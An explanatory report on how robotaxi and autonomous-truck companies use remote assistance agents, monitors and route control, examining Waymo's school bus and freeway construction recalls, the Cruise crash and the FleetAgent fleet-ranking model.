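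Operators have already had minor crashes while steering vehicles remotely. In July 2026, Tesla reported a crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and classed it as a remote operator collision (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). A German report, *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), describes an operator steering a Model Y into a tree stump, causing little damage.

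The fullest account, 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), is a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, so its details are less certain. According to the summary, the crash happened in Houston in May 2026. The car needed help to leave a dead end and ended up on a grassy slope. It was moving at 2 mph when the operator, trying to free it, hit the stump. Nobody was hurt. The summary also mentions two earlier crashes involving remote operators. By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead had counted five interventions by remote operators in the regulator's latest data on Tesla robotaxi crashes (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

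A few low-speed collisions are weak evidence against remote driving, particularly because Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over. In Houston, the speed limit seems to have reduced the damage from the operator's mistake, though it did not prevent the mistake.

### Two kinds of delay

People use the word "latency" for two delays. One is the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The other is the time the agent takes to pick up the request, look at the scene, decide and enter a reply.

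The agent usually takes much longer to respond than the data takes to travel. Waymo's letter gives a median transmission time of 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". If an exchange with an overseas agent took five seconds, the data would spend half a second travelling and the agent would account for most of the rest, so a faster network would hardly change the total.

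Waymo and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey disagree about how much distance affects the delay between remote agents and cars. Waymo wrote that its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, so the route through the network matters more than the mileage. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figure for overseas delay is two thirds higher than its domestic one. Both are right, but the difference is a tenth of a second, which is probably too small to matter when an agent takes several seconds to answer a question about a stopped car.

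It would matter a great deal to someone who was steering. A remote driver watches video that is already out of date and sends commands that arrive later still. Suppose the video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes 80 to return, which are Motional's figures, although its agents do not drive. The total is 0.38 seconds, before the person has had any time to react. In that time, a car covers:

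| Speed | Distance in 0.38 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.7 m |
| 30 mph | 5.1 m |
| 65 mph | 11.0 m |

Steering also depends on constant correction. A driver turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the response is late, the driver may turn the wheel further because nothing seems to be happening, and then have to correct the overshoot. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no comparable threshold for remote assistance in research or federal standards.

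An agent who only advises is outside this loop, because the vehicle brakes and steers itself throughout. A late reply mostly just delays the passenger, but it can do harm if the scene has changed and the vehicle does not detect the change, for example if a crossing guard has stepped into the road and raised a sign since the agent looked. May Mobility's expiry check is a sensible protection against this if the time limit is short enough.

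### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend but not order changes, published preliminary findings in March. The account below comes from its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

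A school bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. It stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. It was daylight, with a clear sky and a dry road.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

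The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the request was open, another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

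The car had therefore responded correctly at first, and it drove on only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The reason for the agent's mistake is still unknown. The preliminary report does not describe what was on the agent's screen, how clear the picture was or how long the agent looked at it.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could answer either one. An agent who recognised the bus but could not see its lights clearly might have given the same reply as one who thought it was an ordinary coach.

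The passing traffic might have misled the agent too, since cars driving past a bus make it look as if the bus is not loading. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the Waymo asked its question because of the passing cars, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

Transmission delay is unlikely to explain the mistake, although the senator's office raised it. The agent was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out both before and after the reply, so a picture that old would still have shown them. A frozen or blurred picture could explain the mistake.

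School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports a finding that the NTSB has not made. The agency has established that the agent's answer was wrong, but it has not determined the probable cause, which could also include the question, the display, the training or the way the car treats a reply. The article says Waymo responded by cooperating with the investigation and running tests with the school district's buses to learn more about the lighting patterns of stop arms. The tests suggest that Waymo saw a problem in the car's perception as well as in the agent's reply.

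The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and was still investigating in November. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the opening, so it would come in 2027 at the earliest.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses. It told NHTSA, the road safety regulator, that it had completed the repair by mid-November, two months before the Austin request. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says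 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not published how many of the incidents involved an agent, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the Austin answer was a rare mistake or part of a pattern.

### Can a vehicle reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. His office rightly concluded that the Austin case "casts doubt" on this. But the companies' assurances differed, and the difference explains much of what went wrong.

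Waymo's most specific promise is that its system "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", given the conditions at the time. The car can check a suggested path against its own measurements of where everything is. If an agent suggests driving through a space that contains a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits.

The Austin reply described what the bus was doing and contained no path. When the car accepted that description, the lane ahead was clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that pupils might step out, and the car could anticipate that only by interpreting the flashing lights correctly, which was what it had asked for help with.

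A car that asks a question because it is unsure has little basis for rejecting the answer. Suppose its software put the chance that the bus's signals were active at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" from the agent should cut the car's estimate to about 8%. The car would be right to trust the agent in most cases, but in this case that trust would lead it to pass the bus. Waymo has not published how its software weighs a reply, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

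Zoox made a much broader promise, writing that even if the agent's picture is out of date, the car will ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". No vehicle can do this in general, because one that could always detect a conflict with reality would not need to ask for help. The promise is believable when the agent suggests a path through a solid object, but much less so when the question is what a light, a hand signal or a handwritten sign means.

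The companies have a partial defence. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed alone, so a car may sometimes already have a high-confidence assessment of the scene when it requests help. It could then reject a reply that contradicted strong evidence, such as a clear image of an extended stop arm. The published findings do not show whether the Austin car lacked such evidence or had it and gave more weight to the agent's reply.

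One of the two possible mistakes is also much more dangerous than the other. If an agent wrongly says that a bus is loading, the car waits for a minute and annoys some drivers behind it, but if the agent wrongly says that it is not, the car may drive on while a child is crossing. A car could therefore accept a "Yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "No". It could also ask separately about the bus and the signals, or offer "I can't tell" as a reply and stay where it is if the agent chooses that. These measures would slow some trips and take up more of the agents' time, but encounters with school buses are a small part of a robotaxi's day.

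Keeping the agent connected after an answer would also help. Waymo's agents normally return to the pool at that point. An agent who kept watching until the car had moved off might have seen the bus's stop arms as the car drew alongside, although a warning would have had to reach the car before it passed the bus.

Motional's figures suggest that the problem could grow. As vehicles get better at steering around obstacles, they need to ask for paths less often, and more of their remaining requests may be about what something means. If so, vehicles will be able to check a smaller share of the replies well.

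### After a collision

A collision changes the agent's work because there may be an injured person in the road. At Waymo, an alert should reach an operator within about 100 milliseconds so that the operator can confirm the collision. Waymo designs the car to pull over even if no one confirms it. The Event Response Team then deals with the police and any passenger, arranges towing, and collects photographs, police reports and sensor logs for the regulators.

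The other companies mainly described how they review events afterwards. Aurora's safety staff must analyse any crash during a remote assistance session, and the company starts recording when the specialist opens the tool. May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout the shift. After an incident, it assesses the risk and decides whether the vehicles can continue operating. Screen recordings are especially useful in a case like Austin, where investigators mainly need to know what the agent could see.

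A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows the work in practice. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned onto 24th Street with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between its front and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb.

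According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. A remote agent could not have prevented the impact, whatever investigators decide about the car's speed. The car had no time to send a question, and at 17 mph it would have travelled more than two metres while data went to Michigan and back, not counting the time a person needs to react. Waymo says it does not design remote assistance to avoid collisions in real time.

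The car stopped in its lane almost at once. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, a little north of where it had hit the girl. It stayed there until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

The order of those steps matters because an agent in another state has only the cameras to see whether anyone is under or near the car. Here the girl had walked to the kerb before the car moved. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include how the agent checked that the way was clear, or how long after the impact the 911 call came. NHTSA's investigation covers both the driving before the impact and Waymo's response afterwards (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

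## Who notices a failure the machine does not report?

The agent in Austin had a request to answer, but a vehicle that makes a confident mistake doesn't send one. Koopman considers overconfidence the great weakness of machine learning. A system that has learned from examples may not detect that a scene is unlike any of them, and so treat it as familiar. In 2026, for instance, Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA, could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

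### Why better agents are not enough

In this invented example, a fleet has 100 perception failures in a month. The vehicles detect 90 of them and request help, and agents answer 98% of the requests correctly. On average, 1.8 requests get a wrong answer. The other ten failures never reach an agent, and they make up about 85% of the 11.8 left uncorrected.

If vehicles report a share *r* of their failures and agents answer a share *a* of those reports correctly, the share of failures left uncorrected is 1 − *ra*. The table shows how this share changes when either *r* or *a* improves.

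| Change | Never reported | Answered wrongly | Total uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| Agents answer every request correctly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vehicles report 95 failures | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Vehicles report 99 failures | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Perfect agents would remove only 15% of the remaining failures, while halving the number of unreported failures would remove about 40%. Agents' wrong answers still matter. Koopman recounts that an agent in San Francisco told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the intersection and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle. Nobody was seriously hurt.

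The example counts all failures equally, although many unreported ones are harmless, such as mistaking one kind of bush for another. The real value of *r* is also very hard to measure, because a vehicle does not record the failures it did not detect.

One remedy is to have vehicles request help even when their uncertainty is slight. This takes up agents' time and delays trips, and it doesn't help when the software registers no uncertainty at all. Koopman warns that tracking how often cars request help can make them less safe if the company pressures its engineers to reduce the number. The easiest way to reduce it is to make the car request help less readily, whether or not its driving improves.

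Somebody else therefore has to notice the other failures. The table lists the main ways this happens.

| Method | Who notices | How fast | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the vehicle | A test driver or safety monitor | At once, if they are paying attention | Tesla's Bay Area service and its Detroit tests |
| Continuous remote monitoring | A remote safety operator or control room operator | Seconds, or longer with many vehicles to watch | Mines, Chinese robotaxis |
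| Automatic alert | Software, which then calls a person | Under a second to send, then seconds or more for the person to respond | Waymo's collision alerts |
| Review of logs | Engineers and safety staff | Days to weeks | Waymo's field monitoring |
| Outside reports | Police, schools, passers-by | Minutes to weeks | School bus cameras in Austin |

### A person in the car

A safety operator in the car can see the road directly and does not depend on an alert from the car. The operator may catch a mistake before it causes harm, but only while paying attention, which is difficult when the car rarely makes mistakes.

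Tesla has moved its monitors out of its Texas cars in stages. When its Austin service began in June 2025, each car had a monitor in the front passenger seat. Rides without one began on January 22, 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI called "a few" of the vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Staff continued to supervise from other cars. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) described a passenger's video that showed them following the taxi. A spotter behind the taxi can see it drift or run a light, but has a poorer view of the road ahead of it.

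The number of cars without monitors grew slowly. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that counts the cars, found one on the first day and eight a month later. In May, Carscoops used the site's data to report 20 across Austin, Dallas and Houston. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (2026) later reported about 30 in Austin and 12 in the other two cities.

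By August, Tesla's whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). The evidence was two weeks of observations by Robotaxi Tracker, whose creator described them to The Verge (IT之家, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*, 2026). In September, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal (AP, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose ‘no control’ fears*, 2026). Even an attentive monitor in a Cybercab could not take over the driving in the usual way.

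Elsewhere, Tesla still relies on people in the car. In a February 2026 filing with California's utilities regulator, described by the blogger DSHR (2026), the company said its service there used a Level 2 system, which requires a licensed driver to sit at the wheel and watch the road throughout. Tesla also has remote operators. In Detroit, it was testing about two dozen Cybercabs in November with temporary steering wheels and human drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026). The same month, Nuro removed the safety drivers from the robotaxis it is testing with Uber around San Francisco. Its employees will be the first to ride in them, and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for public rides.

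Tesla has not published how many crashes its Austin monitors prevented, so it is hard to tell how many failures they caught. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) points out that Tesla's cars there crashed more often than Waymo's, although Tesla's had a monitor aboard for nearly every mile and Waymo's had none. This shows that a monitor does not make up for every weakness in the software. It doesn't show that the monitors were useless, because they may have prevented other crashes, and no monitor can do much about a driver who runs into the back of a stationary taxi.

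### Watching from a distance

A person monitoring remotely sees only what the cameras send. One person can watch several vehicles, which costs less than putting someone in each car, but that person is slower to notice a failure. At the Wilpinjong coal mine, the trainee supervising three dozers was looking for a fault on one of them when another hit an excavator.

The delay grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Suppose a monitor looks at one car at a time for five seconds each. If one car fails at a random moment, the monitor takes a little over three seconds on average to look at it when there are three cars, and about 20 seconds when there are ten. At 30 mph, a car travels about 45 metres in the first case and 270 metres in the second. A monitor who sees all the video feeds on one wall might notice sudden movement sooner, but could easily miss something as small as an extended stop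 arm.

Chinese robotaxi fleets use remote safety operators in place of people in the car. In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allow this for fully driverless taxis in designated areas, with the city's consent, and limit each operator to three vehicles. A comment under Koopman's article repeats a webinar attendee's claim that Chinese companies now have ten or more vehicles per supervisor. If this hearsay is right, the operators can hardly watch each car closely, and their work may be closer to answering requests.

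Waymo does not attempt this kind of watching. It has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every agent only watched cars instead of answering requests, each would have more than 40 to watch.

### Alerts and logs

With automatic alerts, people do not have to watch everything. Software detects a sign of trouble, such as a jolt, hard braking or a car that has not moved for several minutes, and alerts a person. The alert is most useful if detecting the sign does not depend on the part of the system that failed. For example, a motion sensor can register an impact with an object the cameras missed, though only after the impact has happened.

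The person who receives the alert also starts without knowing what is happening. Koopman thinks someone brought into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, and longer if they are working remotely, with poor video and no feel for how the car is moving. An alert can therefore bring help after a crash, but it seldom prevents one that is seconds away.

Reviewing logs is slower, but it can reveal a fault that affects the whole fleet. The reviews that Aurora and other companies described to Senator Markey mostly start from the help sessions. May Mobility, for example, searches a database of its agents' interactions for ones they could have handled better. These reviews are good for finding agents' mistakes, but a vehicle that fails without requesting help leaves no session to review. To find such a failure, engineers have to search ordinary driving records for behaviour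 that looks wrong, and they need some idea of what to look for.

### The cars that passed school buses

The best test of these methods so far began with a software update that Waymo released on August 20, 2025, and that reached most of the fleet by mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

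The cars had detected the buses. Waymo designs its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and the update changed how it predicted the behavior of other road users. The software sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo's explanation includes no request for help and no agent. Nothing prompted a request, because the software had a reason to move the car and the way ahead appeared clear.

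On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. The company's field monitoring found this event, the first that Waymo later traced to the fault. On the same date in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. A local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of the Atlanta case, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Neither Waymo nor the regulator has said whether these were the same encounter.

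The video led the regulator to investigate. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened the investigation on October 17, based on one media report. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other cases because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district had much better evidence, because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. According to The Robot Report, the district counted 19 passings by Waymo cars, including one when a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Koopman points out that the Atlanta reports depended on someone happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. The difference between the two totals may therefore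 be due more to the cameras than to how the cars drove, and a city without cameras or a chance witness might have counted none.

Waymo engineers were looking into a rise in these events and identified the cause in October. On October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

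The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. On December 10 it filed the software recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 citations and no collisions. It also said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the cars had been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Neither claim should be given much weight without a count of how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers encountered.

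The recall did not end the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the district had counted about two dozen cases by January 2026. More followed, including the one on January 12 in which the car did send a query to an agent, who gave the wrong answer. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another on March 25.

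Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified by November 2026 happened after the fix, and the agency will investigate their causes as part of its query into the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix may have worked better than that majority suggests, because the periods before and after it are very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the fix had lasted nearly a year, including the school holidays. If 40 of every 100 incidents came before the fix and 60 after it, the monthly rate would still have fallen by more than half. The fix probably helped, but it clearly did not remove every cause.

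### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath the car. The robotaxi then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about six metres at up to roughly 7 mph, seriously injuring her.

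Koopman notes that the car did not wait for remote help before it moved. The dragging lasted only seconds, so to interrupt it, a person would have had to be watching already, with a view of the woman and a way to stop the car. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, the first clip to reach remote staff was three seconds long, and a 14-second clip followed a few minutes later. Both showed the impact but not the dragging. By the next morning, staff had seen the dragging in longer recordings.

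California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because regulators concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

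A car that has misjudged a collision is poorly equipped to check whether anyone is trapped before it pulls over. In Santa Monica, an agent directed the Waymo car to the kerb. But Waymo's cars can also pull over without an agent's confirmation, so someone trapped underneath might depend on the car's own sensors to detect them.

### Ranking vehicles by urgency

Software might help by showing a small team which vehicles to look at first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs. It uses a language model in a data centre to assess each car's plan, whether or not the car has sent a request for help.

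Each car sends a message listing nearby lanes and crossings, detected objects and their predicted movements, and the path it intends to take. One message is about 40 kilobytes, roughly 1/625 the size of the raw camera images. The system converts each line or path into a form the model can process and keeps the ones most relevant to the planned route. The model then describes the scene, assesses the plan and gives it an urgency score. A score of 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

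To train and test it, the researchers needed examples of bad driving, which are scarce. They took scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and sorted the human drivers' paths into 15 types, such as going straight while speeding up. In some scenes they replaced the real path with one of a different type. For example, a car that had followed another at a steady speed might instead accelerate towards it. Another AI model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. This produced 12,754 samples for training and 1,982 for testing.

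The main measure is the "intervention failure rate", the share of samples in which the system scores the urgency below the human-checked label or more than two points above it. FleetAgent's rate was 12.1%, compared with 15.1% for the model it is built on when that model received the same information as text, and 13.6% for GPT-4o's best result. FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to reply, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 59 metres. That is fast enough to draw attention to a car behaving oddly, but too slow to stop it hitting something just ahead.

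These rates are less impressive than they look. Human driving accounts for 1,693 of the 1,982 test samples, and most of it was presumably safe. If all those samples were labelled 2 or lower and all the altered ones were labelled higher, a program that gave every car a 2 would fail on only 15% of the samples but would be useless for ranking cars. The failure rate also combines missed dangers with false alarms, and control room staff need to know the number of each.

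A more basic limit is that the model relies on the car's own data about the scene. If the car has not detected a pedestrian, the message will not include them. The messages give each object's position, heading and predicted path, but not whether a bus has its red lights on, and the school bus fault arose from those predictions. FleetAgent might catch bad planning by a car that has detected everything correctly. To catch other failures, it would need evidence from outside the car's perception, such as a second set of sensors or a report from another vehicle.

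Peng and colleagues tested the system only on recorded scenes, without a live fleet or human operators. They plan to study whether it helps people make better decisions. That will depend partly on how often it raises false alarms, because operators who get too many may stop looking.

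## Who watches the route for closures, floods and emergency scenes?

A car's sensors cannot detect that a road has closed five miles ahead. The road agency, the weather service or the fire department often knows before any car arrives, and someone at the company can use that information to reroute cars. One decision can divert hundreds of vehicles, whereas a remote assistance agent deals with one vehicle and the scene in front of it.

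### What the job involves

The work starts with collecting notices of roadworks, parades, bad weather, fires and police operations, along with reports from the fleet's own cars. Road agencies usually announce planned closures in advance, but these notices can be wrong because crews start late, finish early or cancel.

Somebody then has to judge what each notice means for the fleet. A closed ramp is easy to interpret, but a flood warning may cover a whole county where most roads will stay dry. Suppose keeping cars out of a low-lying district for an evening costs $4,000 in lost fares, and a car driving into deep water would cost $200,000 in damage and claims. On these invented figures, the company should close the district once the chance of a car driving into deep water passes 2%. It would therefore close many districts that turn out to be safe, making the service less reliable for customers.

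The next step is to mark the area on the map that the cars use. The area may be one ramp, a whole district, or every fast road during heavy rain. Cars on their way there need a new route, cars already inside have to leave or park, and passengers need an explanation. Finally, somebody has to reopen the area. In a mine, staff can check the ground before they unlock an area. A robotaxi company may have nobody near the road, so it has to rely on another notice, a field crew or a car with a driver.

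Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, describes several of these steps. The company can change where and when some or all of its cars operate, based on the time of day, weather or road features. It keeps more of its cars away from events such as parades, and some public safety agencies quickly notify it of areas to avoid. If one car comes across an unplanned closure, Waymo can route the rest of the fleet around it.

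How much a person can do depends on whether the hazard is known before the trip.

| Hazard | Known before the trip? | Main source of information | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled roadworks | Usually | Road agency notices | Mark the ramp or stretch of road for the hours of work |
| Parade or race | Yes | City and police | Send fewer cars nearby |
| Heavy rain | Partly | Forecasts and warnings | Avoid some roads or pause service |
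| Flash flood | Often not | A late warning, a caller or a car | Block the road and turn cars back |
| Fire or crime scene | No | Emergency officials | Clear the area |
| Police slowing traffic | Rarely | The car's own sensors | The car has to slow down |

For hazards that appear during a trip, how quickly staff respond matters most. In another invented example, a crew closes a ramp without notice, and the fleet sends a car down it every four minutes. The first car always has to rely on its own sensors. If staff take 12 minutes from its arrival to find out and block the ramp, three cars go in, compared with two if they take six minutes.

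The arithmetic also depends on the first car detecting the closure. If that car mistakes the closed road for an open one, it sends no warning, and other cars may follow until someone outside the fleet complains.

### Airline dispatchers and drone coordinators

Airlines have the most developed version of this job. Under US rules for scheduled airlines, a dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher holds a federal certificate and checks the weather, route, fuel and airport conditions. The flight cannot leave without the dispatcher's authorization.

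After take-off, the dispatcher tracks the flight and sends the captain new information about weather or closed facilities. If either of them decides that the flight cannot safely reach its destination, the captain must not continue towards it unless there is no safer option. A dispatcher usually handles several flights at once, but every flight has a dispatcher responsible for it until it lands. Because the dispatcher looks at different information from the captain, they may notice a storm that the captain has missed, and they have the authority to object.

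In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, including delivery drones. The rules would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company operating the drones and create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's drone flights. Flight coordinators would oversee particular flights as they happened and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the drones would largely fly themselves.

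The 2025 proposal was not binding, and a final rule can define the jobs differently. Until one takes effect, delivery companies have to use the FAA's older rules, often with waivers or exemptions, and a certificated remote pilot remains responsible for each flight.

The two proposed jobs would split an airline dispatcher's work. The supervisor could cancel all drone flights for an afternoon because of wind, while a coordinator could turn back one drone heading for a storm. But a coordinator watching many drones would have less time to think about each one, and there would be no captain aboard to notice what the coordinator had missed.

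Waymo is right that its remote assistance agents are unlike aircraft dispatchers, but someone still has to do the parts of a dispatcher's job that the agents don't.

### Who does the route work at Waymo and Aurora

Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) describes a fleet dispatch team that kept the right number of cars on the road and managed the mapping and test vehicles. The team's main job was to match cars to demand.

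By 2026 Waymo was recruiting people with much wider authority. Its August job advertisement, *Director, Global Operations Control* (2026), is for the "on-shift operational authority" over the network in every city it serves. The director takes control during disruptions and works with the managers of each local market. Waymo also advertised for someone to evaluate and triage disruptions during a shift. Neither advertisement mentions closures, weather or maps, but the people in these jobs would probably decide when to pull cars off a city's freeways.

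In a January 2026 filing, Waymo (2026) described a team of incident managers on duty at all hours, with more than 100 specialists on call to support them. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company added a way to mark a blacked-out region for the whole fleet and an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Fifty such requests from the same district, unlike a single one, are good evidence of a power cut, so the people watching the route can use the agents' queue as a source.

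Agents can also indicate that a lane is closed or ask the car to use a particular lane, according to Waymo (2024). This helps the car that asked, but a person or a program has to pass the information on to protect the cars behind it.

Waymo's safety committees make the slower decisions. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, and its Safety Board decided on recalls. Several groups therefore share the route work, and the available descriptions do not mention any one person who follows a trip from start to finish, the way an airline dispatcher follows a flight.

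Aurora has fewer roads to watch, because its trucks run between terminals on a small number of long routes, which truckers call lanes. One of its job advertisements lists "lane monitoring" among the duties of its command centre, along with dispatch, mission control and remote assistance. Another is for a director to oversee fleet monitoring, dispatch and incidents. A third (Aurora, 2026) is for a manager who would guide trip assignments and make "timely risk decisions within defined guardrails".

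Aurora accepts the comparison to dispatchers more readily than Waymo does. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the company's remote assistance specialists advise a truck as "traditional dispatch" advises a human driver. Aurora has in mind a trucking dispatcher, who passes on information and instructions, while Waymo has in mind an airline dispatcher, who also has a legal duty to follow the flight.

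Aurora divides the work of dealing with weather between people and trucks. In 2025 it monitored the weather on its only commercial driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. Its trucks could detect sudden rain, pull off the road and wait for a crew, according to aggregoctt's *Aurora’s autonomous trucks are now driving at night*. The company had not finished validating them for rain. A missed forecast could therefore leave a truck stranded, but that is much better than having it drive on through rain before that work was done.

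### The freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway service provided the best test of route-watching in 2026. On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. On April 19, five more did the same there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, calls these zones "pre-planned".

The Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six entries on April 20, nine days after the first. It addressed what had gone wrong in Phoenix by restricting freeway driving until Waymo had better information about closures and a better way to respond to them.

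On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to the recall report, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

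Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA dates to June 17, Waymo promised better software and "additional operational protocols" but gave few details.

The July 2 version gives more detail. The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them, and to give remote assistance more ability to help a car that has entered one. The report does not describe the extra help.

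Waymo started installing the software on June 16 and finished by June 29. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

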